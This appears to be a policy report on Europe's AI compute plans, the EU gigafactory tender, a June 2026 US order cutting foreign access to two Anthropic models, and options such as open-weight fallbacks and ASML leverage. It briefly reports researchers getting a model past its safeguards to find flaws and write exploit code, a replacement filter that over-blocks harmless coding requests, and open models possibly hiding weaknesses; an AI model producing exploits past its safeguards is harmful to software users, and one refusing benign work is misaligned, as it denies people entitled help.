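Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will reach almost 21 GW by 2031. France would have 37% of it, about 7.8 GW, which is nearly four times Europe's entire current capacity. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced, which seems optimistic because many sites still need a grid connection.

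The plans would also increase Europe's data-centre capacity more than European ownership of it. An Abu Dhabi fund is a lead investor at Fouju, and Brookfield is Canadian. The Narvik and Loughton sites have British or Norwegian owners, but Microsoft has contracted to rent their accelerators.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the EU's public programme and buys supercomputers with EU and national government money. Its *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 AI factories in 16 countries, with 13 smaller "antennas" attached, for an investment of €2.6 billion. An AI factory combines a supercomputer with free advice and computing time for researchers and small companies. The most powerful, at the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s.

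AI factories suit research better than commercial services. Mistral trained an early model on Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy, but now builds its own data centres. Alexandru Voica of the London video company Synthesia told S&P Global (2025) that companies can move work around much more easily in the big commercial clouds.

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) require at least 100,000 accelerators at only three of them, and only in a second phase, though news reports often give that figure for all seven. The division of countries comes from Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

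| | Medium gigafactories | Large gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Countries offering to host | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
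| EU money for each, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for each, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The tender counts one B200 as 3.2 H100s and one Rubin as about 7.3, so a bidder could meet the large minimum with 31,250 B200s or about 13,800 Rubins. The Rubins would fit in 192 racks. Mistral has already borrowed money for 13,800 accelerators of an older type.

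At their minimum size, the seven gigafactories would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the world total of 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports. World capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, 600,000 would be about 0.1% of the total by the end of 2028.

### How much of the €30 billion is firm

Reports of €10 billion, €20 billion and €1 billion are all correct, but they measure different things. The EU's part is:

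first phase: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

second phase: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

The EU has committed only the first €1 billion of its €5 billion share. The remaining €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028–2034, which governments have yet to agree. National governments must at least match both sums, which brings public money to €10 billion. The Commission hopes to attract the other €20 billion from private investors. With the matching national money, the firm public total is about €2 billion, less than Mistral raised in its September funding round.

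The EU and national governments will buy computing time over five years, but they will start paying only when a gigafactory opens. The consortium has to raise all the money to build it, although having a guaranteed customer should make borrowing easier.

A further rule limits the EU's payments to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. On Epoch AI's costs for servers and networks, $26 billion per gigawatt, a large gigafactory of the minimum size would get far less than its €1 billion ceiling:

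31,250 B200s × 2,090 W ≈ 65 MW

65 MW × $26 billion per GW ≈ $1.7 billion, or about €1.5 billion

€1.5 billion × 17% ≈ €250 million

A consortium would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost €4–5 billion, which suggests that it expects sites well above the minimum, but even those would probably receive less than the full amount. The EU may therefore spend less than €5 billion even if its next budget provides the money.

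### Bids and dates

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium gigafactories to February to give governments time to finish their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Bidding for large gigafactories closed on 3 December.

One public bid comes from Nokia, Telia, Nscale, the Finnish cloud company Verda and the Estonian energy storage company Skeleton. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reports that their gigafactory would link sites in Oulu (Finland), Iru (Estonia) and Valmiera (Latvia) with a Swedish site that the partners have yet to choose. All four countries have backed the medium category. A group of French companies has also announced a bid, called AION.

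EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each winner then has up to 18 months to open its first phase. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the opening date. The later deadlines make the second half of 2028 more likely, especially for the medium sites. The second phase needs the new EU budget and can take another year, so few gigafactories are likely to reach full size before 2029.

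### What one gigafactory could train

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a large gigafactory of the minimum size devoted all its chips to one training run for 90 days, at 35% utilisation, it would reach:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With B200s the result would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, because the tender's index rates them more highly than their speed in ordinary training justifies. Either figure is roughly half the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest known runs. But both are several times the training compute of Mistral's Large 4, and more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. In the first phase, a large gigafactory could do about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

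A European lab could therefore train a model on the scale of today's frontier if it had a whole gigafactory to itself, but that is unlikely. The public share is at most about a third of the capacity, and operators are only required to combine it into one block for a very large run on a "best-efforts" basis. The lab would also need computing time for experiments, which usually use much more than the final training run. Today's frontier here means runs from 2025 and 2026, whereas the full-size gigafactory would probably open in 2029.

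### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). When the Commission first outlined the law in April 2025, it planned faster permits for data centres that use energy and water efficiently. It also wanted public bodies to use common criteria when buying cloud services, so that the most sensitive work would run on highly secure services based in the EU. The European Parliament and national governments must still approve the proposal.

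Tripling capacity in that time means growth of 17–25% a year. This would be two or three times as fast as the IEA forecasts for Europe, but much slower than the growth of AI compute worldwide. More efficient chips would close part of that gap, though other countries will install them too.

More data centres would not necessarily make Europe more independent. The Commission's impact assessment for the Act found that developers often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts earn back the investment faster, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by Open Future, a European think tank funded mostly by charitable foundations. If most of the new capacity is leased to these companies, the Act will add capacity in Europe but do little to change who controls it. The rules on public purchasing could do more, because they would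 give European cloud companies customers.

### Whether the gigafactories will serve their purpose

The accelerators will almost certainly be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but such letters don't normally oblige anyone to deliver. In preliminary slides from June, EuroHPC JU told bidders to comply with any American restrictions on the use of American chips. Yet the tender calls for the sites to be immune from interference through foreign laws, and a gigafactory full of Nvidia chips cannot fully meet both demands.

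EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase, and requires plans for a European software stack within four years of opening. It probably can't ask for more, since no European company yet sells a competitive accelerator in large numbers. But bidders have only a modest incentive to go further, because "EU added value", which includes technological sovereignty, makes up 12% of the quality score, compared with 40% for financial feasibility.

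Spreading a gigafactory over several countries looks like a way to please more governments at the expense of performance. The tender limits this loss of performance by requiring at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) argue that training across several sites could help Europe get round the shortage of power at any single location and the difficulty of agreeing on one host. Both work for RAND, an American research institute funded mostly by the US government. They also attribute Europe's lag mainly to a lack of European capital, which distributed training does not address.

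Finding customers may be harder than building the sites. The Berlin think tank interface, funded mainly by foundations and public bodies, argues that demand will decide whether the gigafactories pay off. Its study, which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung also published, finds that only leading AI labs such as OpenAI, xAI and Google need very large-scale computing. Europe's nearest equivalent is Mistral, which already has its own data centres.

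There is some evidence of unmet demand. Synthesia told S&P Global in 2025 that it sometimes had to use American data centres because Europe lacked capacity. Public bodies will also buy computing time for researchers and small companies that could not otherwise afford it. But a gigafactory would need a great many customers of Synthesia's size to fill the two-thirds of its capacity that governments do not buy.

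American cloud companies could fill it quickly, and the tender lets them rent capacity as "anchor customers". The services they sell from that capacity may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. The operator must still screen all users and explain how it will bring in more European customers over time. Renting to Microsoft for the first few years could make a site affordable, but the operator might come to depend on that income and keep renewing the contract. A limit on the share that any one foreign company may rent, set in advance and falling each year, would protect European users better than a plan to find more of them later.

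## Losing access to American AI, and what Europe could withhold in return

The owner of a European data centre with Nvidia chips cannot run Claude on them, because Anthropic does not release its models' parameters. Europeans use these models over the internet, and in June 2026 the US government ended access to two of them within hours. Europe could withhold ASML's machines in return, since nobody makes leading-edge chips in quantity without them. But halting deliveries would take about a year to reduce the supply of chips, and the United States could stop ASML's production much sooner by withholding parts.

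### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable, the version for the public, has strong safeguards against such use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders of computer systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos through the programme.

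Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

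Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from two of the company's models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

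The two sides disagreed about the danger. Sacks compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

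On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable stayed offline. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline. It now has an extra filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

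The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos until September. Anthropic had agreed to give it access around the start of June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The American order explains at most part of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic were already discussing how the agency could use the model securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. By contrast, ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

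### From controlling chips to controlling the use of a model

American export controls on AI first applied to physical shipments of chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the parameters, or weights, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

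A file of weights can cross a border much as a chip can. But a customer in Lyon who uses Fable never receives the weights, and only sends questions to a server and gets answers back. To stop such use, the Commerce Department had to treat access to the running model as an export.

It did so with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence, without a published rule or a period for comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter, however, applied to foreigners from every country. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the "deemed export" concept, under which releasing controlled technology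 to a foreign national counts as sending it to that person's home country.

The argument is weakest in assuming that answering a question "releases" the technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.

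The government could argue that answers do release technology, because rivals can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

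Legion, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether it was lawful. Even a good legal case gives European users little protection, because a company with 90 minutes to comply will do so before going to court.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out significant computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This is a more conventional way to control remote use, because it applies to the shipment of the chip and so avoids the question of whether remote use is an export. European data centre owners with large Chinese customers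 will have to choose between those customers and easy access to Nvidia's chips.

### Coercion or a clumsy response

Many European politicians saw the June order as proof that dependence on American AI is dangerous. The French president warned that governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States acted without published criteria and, at first, made no exceptions for allies. They add that customers usually had no contractual remedy. They expect the precedent to spread to other companies, and OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests it already has.

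In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis considers these fears exaggerated. He describes the order as a hasty response to a security problem, made with the only tool available. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive options than shutting down one of its own most profitable companies.

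Théodore Christakis, a law professor based in France, makes the most detailed case for this view in *The Anthropic episode*. According to him, officials first wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable for everyone, including Americans, but had no quick legal way to force this. American emergency sanctions require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and no agency can recall AI software as it might recall a medicine. Export law was ready to use, but it applies to foreigners. On his account, the nationality rule resulted from the use of export law and was not aimed at Europe.

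Christakis is probably right about the original motive. But the exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos for American organisations first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners at the end of the month. This put hospitals and power companies in allied countries at a disadvantage, whatever the government had intended.

The next order could also be more selective. In June, American users lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. According to HSF Kramer, the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can tell the two groups apart, the government could cut off Europeans while American voters kept access. That would greatly reduce the domestic harm that makes Reiners doubt a deliberate cut-off.

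The June episode is a poor guide to how much damage this would do. Fable had been available for three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and its users could go back to an older Claude model. A European bank that had spent a year building its software around one model would have a much harder time. Planning for such a loss makes sense whether the cause is hostility, a mistaken security warning or a dispute between Washington and one company.

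### Models that stay inside the lab

Europe could also lose access without a government order, if a lab chose to withhold its models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos before the Commerce Department intervened, and Anthropic and OpenAI now both have stronger models that they haven't released. A lab might keep such a model to itself because it is too dangerous to sell, too expensive to run for the public, or more valuable for the lab's own research than as a product.

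This risk is harder to reduce by diplomacy. Even if Washington promised never to block exports to Europe, a lab could still decide to sell nothing. European companies might then have to compete with products designed by a model they cannot buy. European officials would also know less about the strongest models than their American counterparts. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which the US government can examine new models for up to 30 days before release, and Anthropic has promised the government expanded early access. The EU can demand information under its AI Act, but only about models the Act covers, and it may not cover a model that a Californian lab uses only internally.

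### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponised interdependence" in 2019. Trade and communication networks often depend on a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. As Woodward and Rogoyski summarise Farrell and Newman's argument, the state can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect).

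American AI labs make both possible. The June order used them as a chokepoint. They could also be used to watch customers, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and an American court could demand that data under the CLOUD Act.

Hosting a hub does not always give Europe control over it. SWIFT, the main messaging system for international bank payments, is a Belgian cooperative. In 2018 it suspended Iranian banks under threat of American sanctions, although the EU wanted them to stay connected. The United States had more power over SWIFT's member banks than Europe was willing to use to defend SWIFT. ASML has a similar weakness because it is a Dutch company that uses American parts and sells mostly to Asian customers.

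### If Europe stopped ASML's deliveries or servicing

If the Netherlands stopped all exports of new EUV machines in January, fabs would keep making chips as before with the machines they have. New machines take months to install and qualify, and their first wafers take months more to process, so the halt would begin to reduce the number of finished chips only after about a year.

The loss would then be very large. With ASML's capacity of about 65 standard EUV machines a year, and Dylan Patel's three and a half machines for each yearly gigawatt of AI chips, it comes to:

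65 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 19 GW

If every machine were used to make AI chips, each year of the embargo would cut the world's annual output of new accelerators by 19 GW. The true figure is lower because many machines print memory and phone chips. Losing even a third of the 19 GW would seriously hurt companies that plan to build gigawatts of data centres every year.

Withholding service would work faster. EUV machines need replacement mirrors, parts for the tin-droplet generator, and specialists who can repair them. Failure rates are a commercial secret, but suppose that 3% of a fab's machines develop a fault each week that it cannot repair without ASML:

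after 12 weeks: 0.97¹² ≈ 69% still running

after 26 weeks: 0.97²⁶ ≈ 45% still running

Spare parts would delay the decline, and engineers could strip broken machines to repair others. Wafers already past their EUV steps would keep coming out for months. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could also disable its machines at TSMC remotely, a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Using that ability against a customer in peacetime would halt production at once, but it would also give every chipmaker a reason to stop depending on ASML.

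A narrower embargo, covering only machines shipped to the United States, would be weaker because most leading-edge chips for American companies are made in Taiwan. TSMC could install more machines there and fewer in Arizona. To hurt Nvidia, Europe would have to hurt TSMC, which has not harmed Europe and is building a fab in Dresden.

### Dutch and European powers

EUV machines are dual-use goods, with possible military as well as civilian uses, so exporting them from the EU requires permission. Deliveries to the United States can normally use a general EU licence for close allies, whereas deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea need specific approval from the Dutch government. The Netherlands could therefore most easily block deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea, even though its dispute would be with the United States. It would also have to justify a refusal on security grounds, and retaliation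 for losing access to American AI would be a weak argument in court.

The EU's tool for countering economic pressure is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It allows countermeasures, including export restrictions, when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. The Commission has about four months to examine a case, and national governments then have another eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. The process can therefore take roughly half a year, whereas the Fable shutdown lasted less than three weeks. The June order also wasn't tied to any demand on Europe, so it probably wouldn't have counted as coercion.

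### Retaliation and the cost to Europe

The United States could answer an embargo by stopping shipments of the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. It could do this in a day with a letter like the one Anthropic received. ASML builds more than one EUV machine a week, so unless it keeps a large stock of light sources, production would stop within months. This would also affect spare parts for existing machines, which Washington could try to direct to American fabs.

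The times in the table are rough estimates. They show why Europe would be at a disadvantage in a quick exchange of threats.

| Withheld item | Who could withhold it | First effect | Main cost to whoever withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | United States | hours | lost sales, and customers who try other suppliers |
| Light sources for ASML | United States | weeks to months | fewer chips for American companies later |
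| New accelerators | United States | months | lost sales for Nvidia |
| Servicing of EUV machines | Netherlands, EU | weeks to months | chip shortages in Europe as well |
| New EUV machines | Netherlands, EU | about a year | most of ASML's EUV sales, €11.6 billion in 2025 |
| Rare earths and gallium | China | weeks to months | foreign investment in rival mines and refineries |

The United States could respond by restricting more than chips, because Europe also relies on it for cloud services, liquefied gas and much of its defence.

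European companies would suffer even without retaliation. ASML would lose orders, and so would its suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf. NXP buys chips from TSMC, so a shortage at TSMC would reach European car factories. The planned AI gigafactories would have to compete for a smaller supply of accelerators just as they were due to open.

In the longer run, ASML's customers and their governments would pay for an alternative to its machines. Woodward and Rogoyski compare dependence on American AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo even though it was an American ally. A European threat to withhold ASML's machines would give other countries the same reason to develop their own. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, is already developing X-ray lithography. It may fail, and replacing EUV would probably take more than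 a decade, but an embargo would bring the company more money.

### Pax Silica and China's minerals

Pax Silica is an American initiative to build an alliance of countries around the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The EU joined in late June 2026, while Fable was still offline. Reiners reports that France had objected until it received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips, for example those on ASML's machines. The EU's top digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request there was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise.

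The talks suggest that Europe's bargaining power was limited. The EU kept its freedom to decide where ASML sells, but could not use it to gain access to technology that others control. Leaders at the G7 summit in June had also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but by October Reiners saw American controls on frontier models tightening.

The United States wants European support because China dominates the supply of critical minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets, and produces nearly all of its gallium. ASML needs these magnets for the motors that move wafers in its machines, so China could also disrupt ASML's production. New mines and refineries take years to build, so Pax Silica cannot reduce the dependence on China soon.

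China has shown that a country can win concessions by controlling a bottleneck. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within two months Ford had halted a plant in Chicago for a week and European car suppliers had stopped production lines. The United States and China reached a deal in June, China resumed exports, and in July the United States dropped its new restrictions on chip design software.

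China's rare-earth restrictions worked for three reasons that would not apply if Europe withheld ASML's machines. Factories use up magnets every day, so shortages appeared quickly, as they did when China held back Nexperia's cheap chips. China can also process rare earths without American parts, which ASML needs for its machines. Finally, one government could impose the restrictions and accept the losses, whereas an embargo on EUV machines would need the cooperation of the Dutch government, probably a majority of EU states, and ASML, whose shareholders would object.

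ASML therefore helps Europe refuse American demands but gives it little power to make the United States act. The Netherlands can resist American demands about where ASML sells, and an American government considering a permanent cut-off of chips or models would have to weigh the damage to its own chip supply a year or two later. That makes a long embargo against Europe less likely, but it would not restore a model that had been withdrawn suddenly. Europe might get further by asking for something Washington could easily grant, such as 30 days' notice before a withdrawal and continued access for allied hospitals, banks and power companies. Japan and South Korea also supply things the United States cannot replace and also lost Fable, so a joint request would be harder to turn down than Viola's request.

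## Choosing what Europe should build, and by when it could work

Thirty days' notice before a withdrawal would not help a hospital much if it had no other model to switch to. A government could have a replacement running on its own machines within a year, but most other ways of reducing Europe's dependence would take until about 2030 or later. The table compares five options, which governments can combine. The costs are rough.

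| Course | Cost | First useful date | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One European frontier lab at full scale | $240–450 billion over three years, less revenue | late 2028, on rented computing | American models | American chips, Asian fabs | more than six months behind on private tests after 2028 |
| Foreign-owned compute in exchange for access | $0.9–1.5 trillion, mostly private | 2028 for early sites, 2030–31 for most | shortage of local computing | American models, chips and owners | contracts with no firm right to access |
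| Open-weight models on European hardware | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars per country | late 2027 | sudden loss of every model | Chinese developers, American chips | a failed switchover test, or no good new model for a year |
| Stronger European bottlenecks | €8–12 billion for chip design, more for packaging | 2027–28 for more ASML machines, about 2030 for the rest | some exposure to long embargoes | sudden cut-offs | rival machines in volume production |
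| Pooling with the UK, Canada, Japan and others | little for joint talks, a shared bill for projects | late 2027 for access terms | weak bargaining position | American chips and military protection | a member signs its own deal |

### A lab at full scale

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on computing. Suppose that a European lab began at that level and had to double or triple its computing budget each year to keep up:

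$18 billion + $36 billion + $72 billion = $126 billion

$18 billion + $54 billion + $162 billion = $234 billion

Computing is slightly more than half of Anthropic's operating costs, so the whole lab would need about $240–450 billion over three years, minus its revenue. The newsletter *The Future's Not Set* uses a similar figure, $500 billion, for a "moonshot" to build a sovereign model. The lab would cost 0.4–0.7% of the EU's economic output a year. Europe could afford that if governments gave it the same priority as defence, but only about €2 billion of public money is firmly committed to the AI gigafactories.

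The lab would also struggle to find enough computing capacity in Europe. At cost, $18 billion a year would pay for three one-gigawatt campuses like the one described earlier. At rental prices, it would pay for about half that capacity. Europe's large AI data centres total roughly 2 GW, and most of them already have users. Until about 2030, the lab would have to rent much of its capacity abroad, probably in the United States, where that capacity would be subject to government orders.

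Few people recommend this course for the EU alone. Woodward and Rogoyski consider it unrealistic for countries that start with little, because they cannot buy the leading labs' accumulated know-how. *The Future's Not Set* attributes a less settled view to Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about "middle powers", countries with money and industry but no frontier AI. In this view, they may eventually have to choose between managed dependence and committing fully to building their own AI.

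A cheaper route might be to attract an existing lab. In March 2026, Leicht discussed in *Threading the Needle* whether American allies could poach one. Researchers can move, but the US government could treat moving a model's parameters abroad as an export, and Anthropic's largest data centres are in the United States.

Funding a lab in stages would limit the loss if it failed. Mistral already has staff, customers and €3 billion of new capital, so governments could buy its services now and decide on a much larger sum at the end of 2028. By then Mistral should have trained at least one model on its new cluster. If that model were still more than six months behind the leading models on tests with unpublished questions, giving the company ten times the money would be hard to justify.

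### Trading data centres and factories for access

Europe 2031, a scenario about the EU's decline in AI, argues that a continent with a large share of the world's compute is harder to cut off. On current plans Europe's share, including the United Kingdom and Norway, rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls below 5% in 2031 as other regions build faster. In the scenario's more hopeful branch, Europe reaches 15% of a world total of 373 GW:

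0.15 × 373 GW ≈ 56 GW

Europe would have between 17.5 and 21 GW by default, depending on the version of the forecast, so this means another 35–39 GW. At Epoch AI's costs, that would take $0.9–1.5 trillion of investment. The new sites would use around 250–270 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects total EU electricity demand to grow between 2025 and 2030. Even if Europe decided in 2026 to build them, most of the capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031.

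Chip factories are already producing as much as they can, so Europe's extra accelerators would have to come from someone else's share. Europe 2031 assumes that about nine percentage points would come from the United States' share, and that Europe would use its place in the supply chain to get them. But the EU could not get even an informal promise of chips when it joined Pax Silica.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) sets a lower target of at least 10% of world compute, which would be 37 GW in 2031. It defines sovereignty as leverage and choice, and rejects building a European version of everything. The institute's largest known donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which rents out data centres. The advice therefore fits Ellison's interests, though this does not make it wrong.

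Leicht puts more weight on using AI than on hosting it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht's later essay "Alliance Engine" applies this to factories. American labs would supply the models, and European manufacturers the industrial data and expertise. Governments would use subsidies and looser rules on industrial data to encourage joint ventures. Each side would then need the other, so neither could easily take all the gains. In the same essay, Leicht accepts that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy" by itself.

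The sharpest reply to the essay is *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), in which the competition economist Cristina Caffarra argues that the plan moves Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. A follow-up, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power. That power depends on having an alternative, and a factory built around one lab's model no longer has one. A contract would not help for long, because circumstances change and long-term commitments are hard to enforce. Caffarra points to companies that built their businesses on American app stores and search engines and found that the owners set the terms.

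The dispute depends on how much it costs a customer to switch models. Suppose a machine-tool maker has connected a model to its designs, prices and customer records, and switching to another would cost €20 million. When the contract ends, the lab can demand almost €20 million more before the manufacturer would save money by leaving. If switching costs only €2 million, the lab can demand almost €2 million more.

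Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that, so far, AI customers can change supplier easily. That is evidence against Caffarra's comparison with app stores, but it is limited because most of those customers had not rebuilt a factory around one model. Leicht is also less confident than Caffarra's account suggests, telling 80,000 Hours that an alliance-wide supply chain is the best outcome but that many factors make worse ones more likely.

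Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests a way to combine the two positions. It agrees that industrial AI is the most realistic opening for middle powers, but adds that they need portability, the ability to move their work to another supplier. A manufacturer could keep its data in its own systems, write its own tests, and run them on a second model every few months. Governments that subsidise joint ventures with American labs should make portability a condition of the subsidy. Portability costs little, and without it Caffarra is probably right about who will get the profits.

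### Open models and their Chinese developers

An open-weight model on European hardware is the most obvious second model. Woodward and Rogoyski make the fullest case for it, as part of a strategy that also includes negotiated access, shared regional computing, more trained specialists and ordinary cyber security. They advise critical organisations to use two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback, and to regularly rehearse switching. They estimate that the hardware would cost a country without frontier AI tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million more.

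These figures are plausible for government and critical infrastructure. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. With B200s, the servers would cost:

64 × 2,090 W ≈ 134 kW

0.134 MW × $26 million per MW ≈ $3.5 million

A budget of $200 million would buy about 57 such groups, or some 3,600 accelerators. The servers would draw about 7.6 MW, or nearly 11 MW with cooling and electrical losses, which is far easier to connect than a gigawatt. At half a byte each, the parameters would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so keeping a copy is cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing one locally, because a government could close a download site or a hosted service as easily as it closed Fable.

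This course depends heavily on China, because Chinese labs make most of the best open models. The Chinese government could stop future releases, perhaps after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Models already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind newer ones. If nothing replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag would grow from 93 days to 486 by the end of 2027.

The US government could also restrict the fallback. In July 2026, after reports that it might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 founders and companies asked it to keep them available. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others published a joint defence of open models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. The government could also forbid buyers of Nvidia's chips to run Chinese models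 on them, which would make both the closed models and the fallback dependent on American permission.

Models also pose security risks. They may contain hidden weaknesses that tests miss, and anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. Moonshot warns that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. A hospital can reduce the danger by running the model on an isolated network and giving it only the passwords it needs, though a determined developer might still hide a weakness in it.

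Replacements from elsewhere are weaker but usable. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo was only 84 days further behind than Kimi, though it is American. Mistral's Large 4 is the best European candidate. Aleph Alpha, which had given up competing on large models, released a German-English reasoning model called Kolibri on 3 October. Hoeijmakers (2026) finds the model interesting mainly for the industrial money and cloud infrastructure around it, in *Kolibri and Europe’s Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem*.

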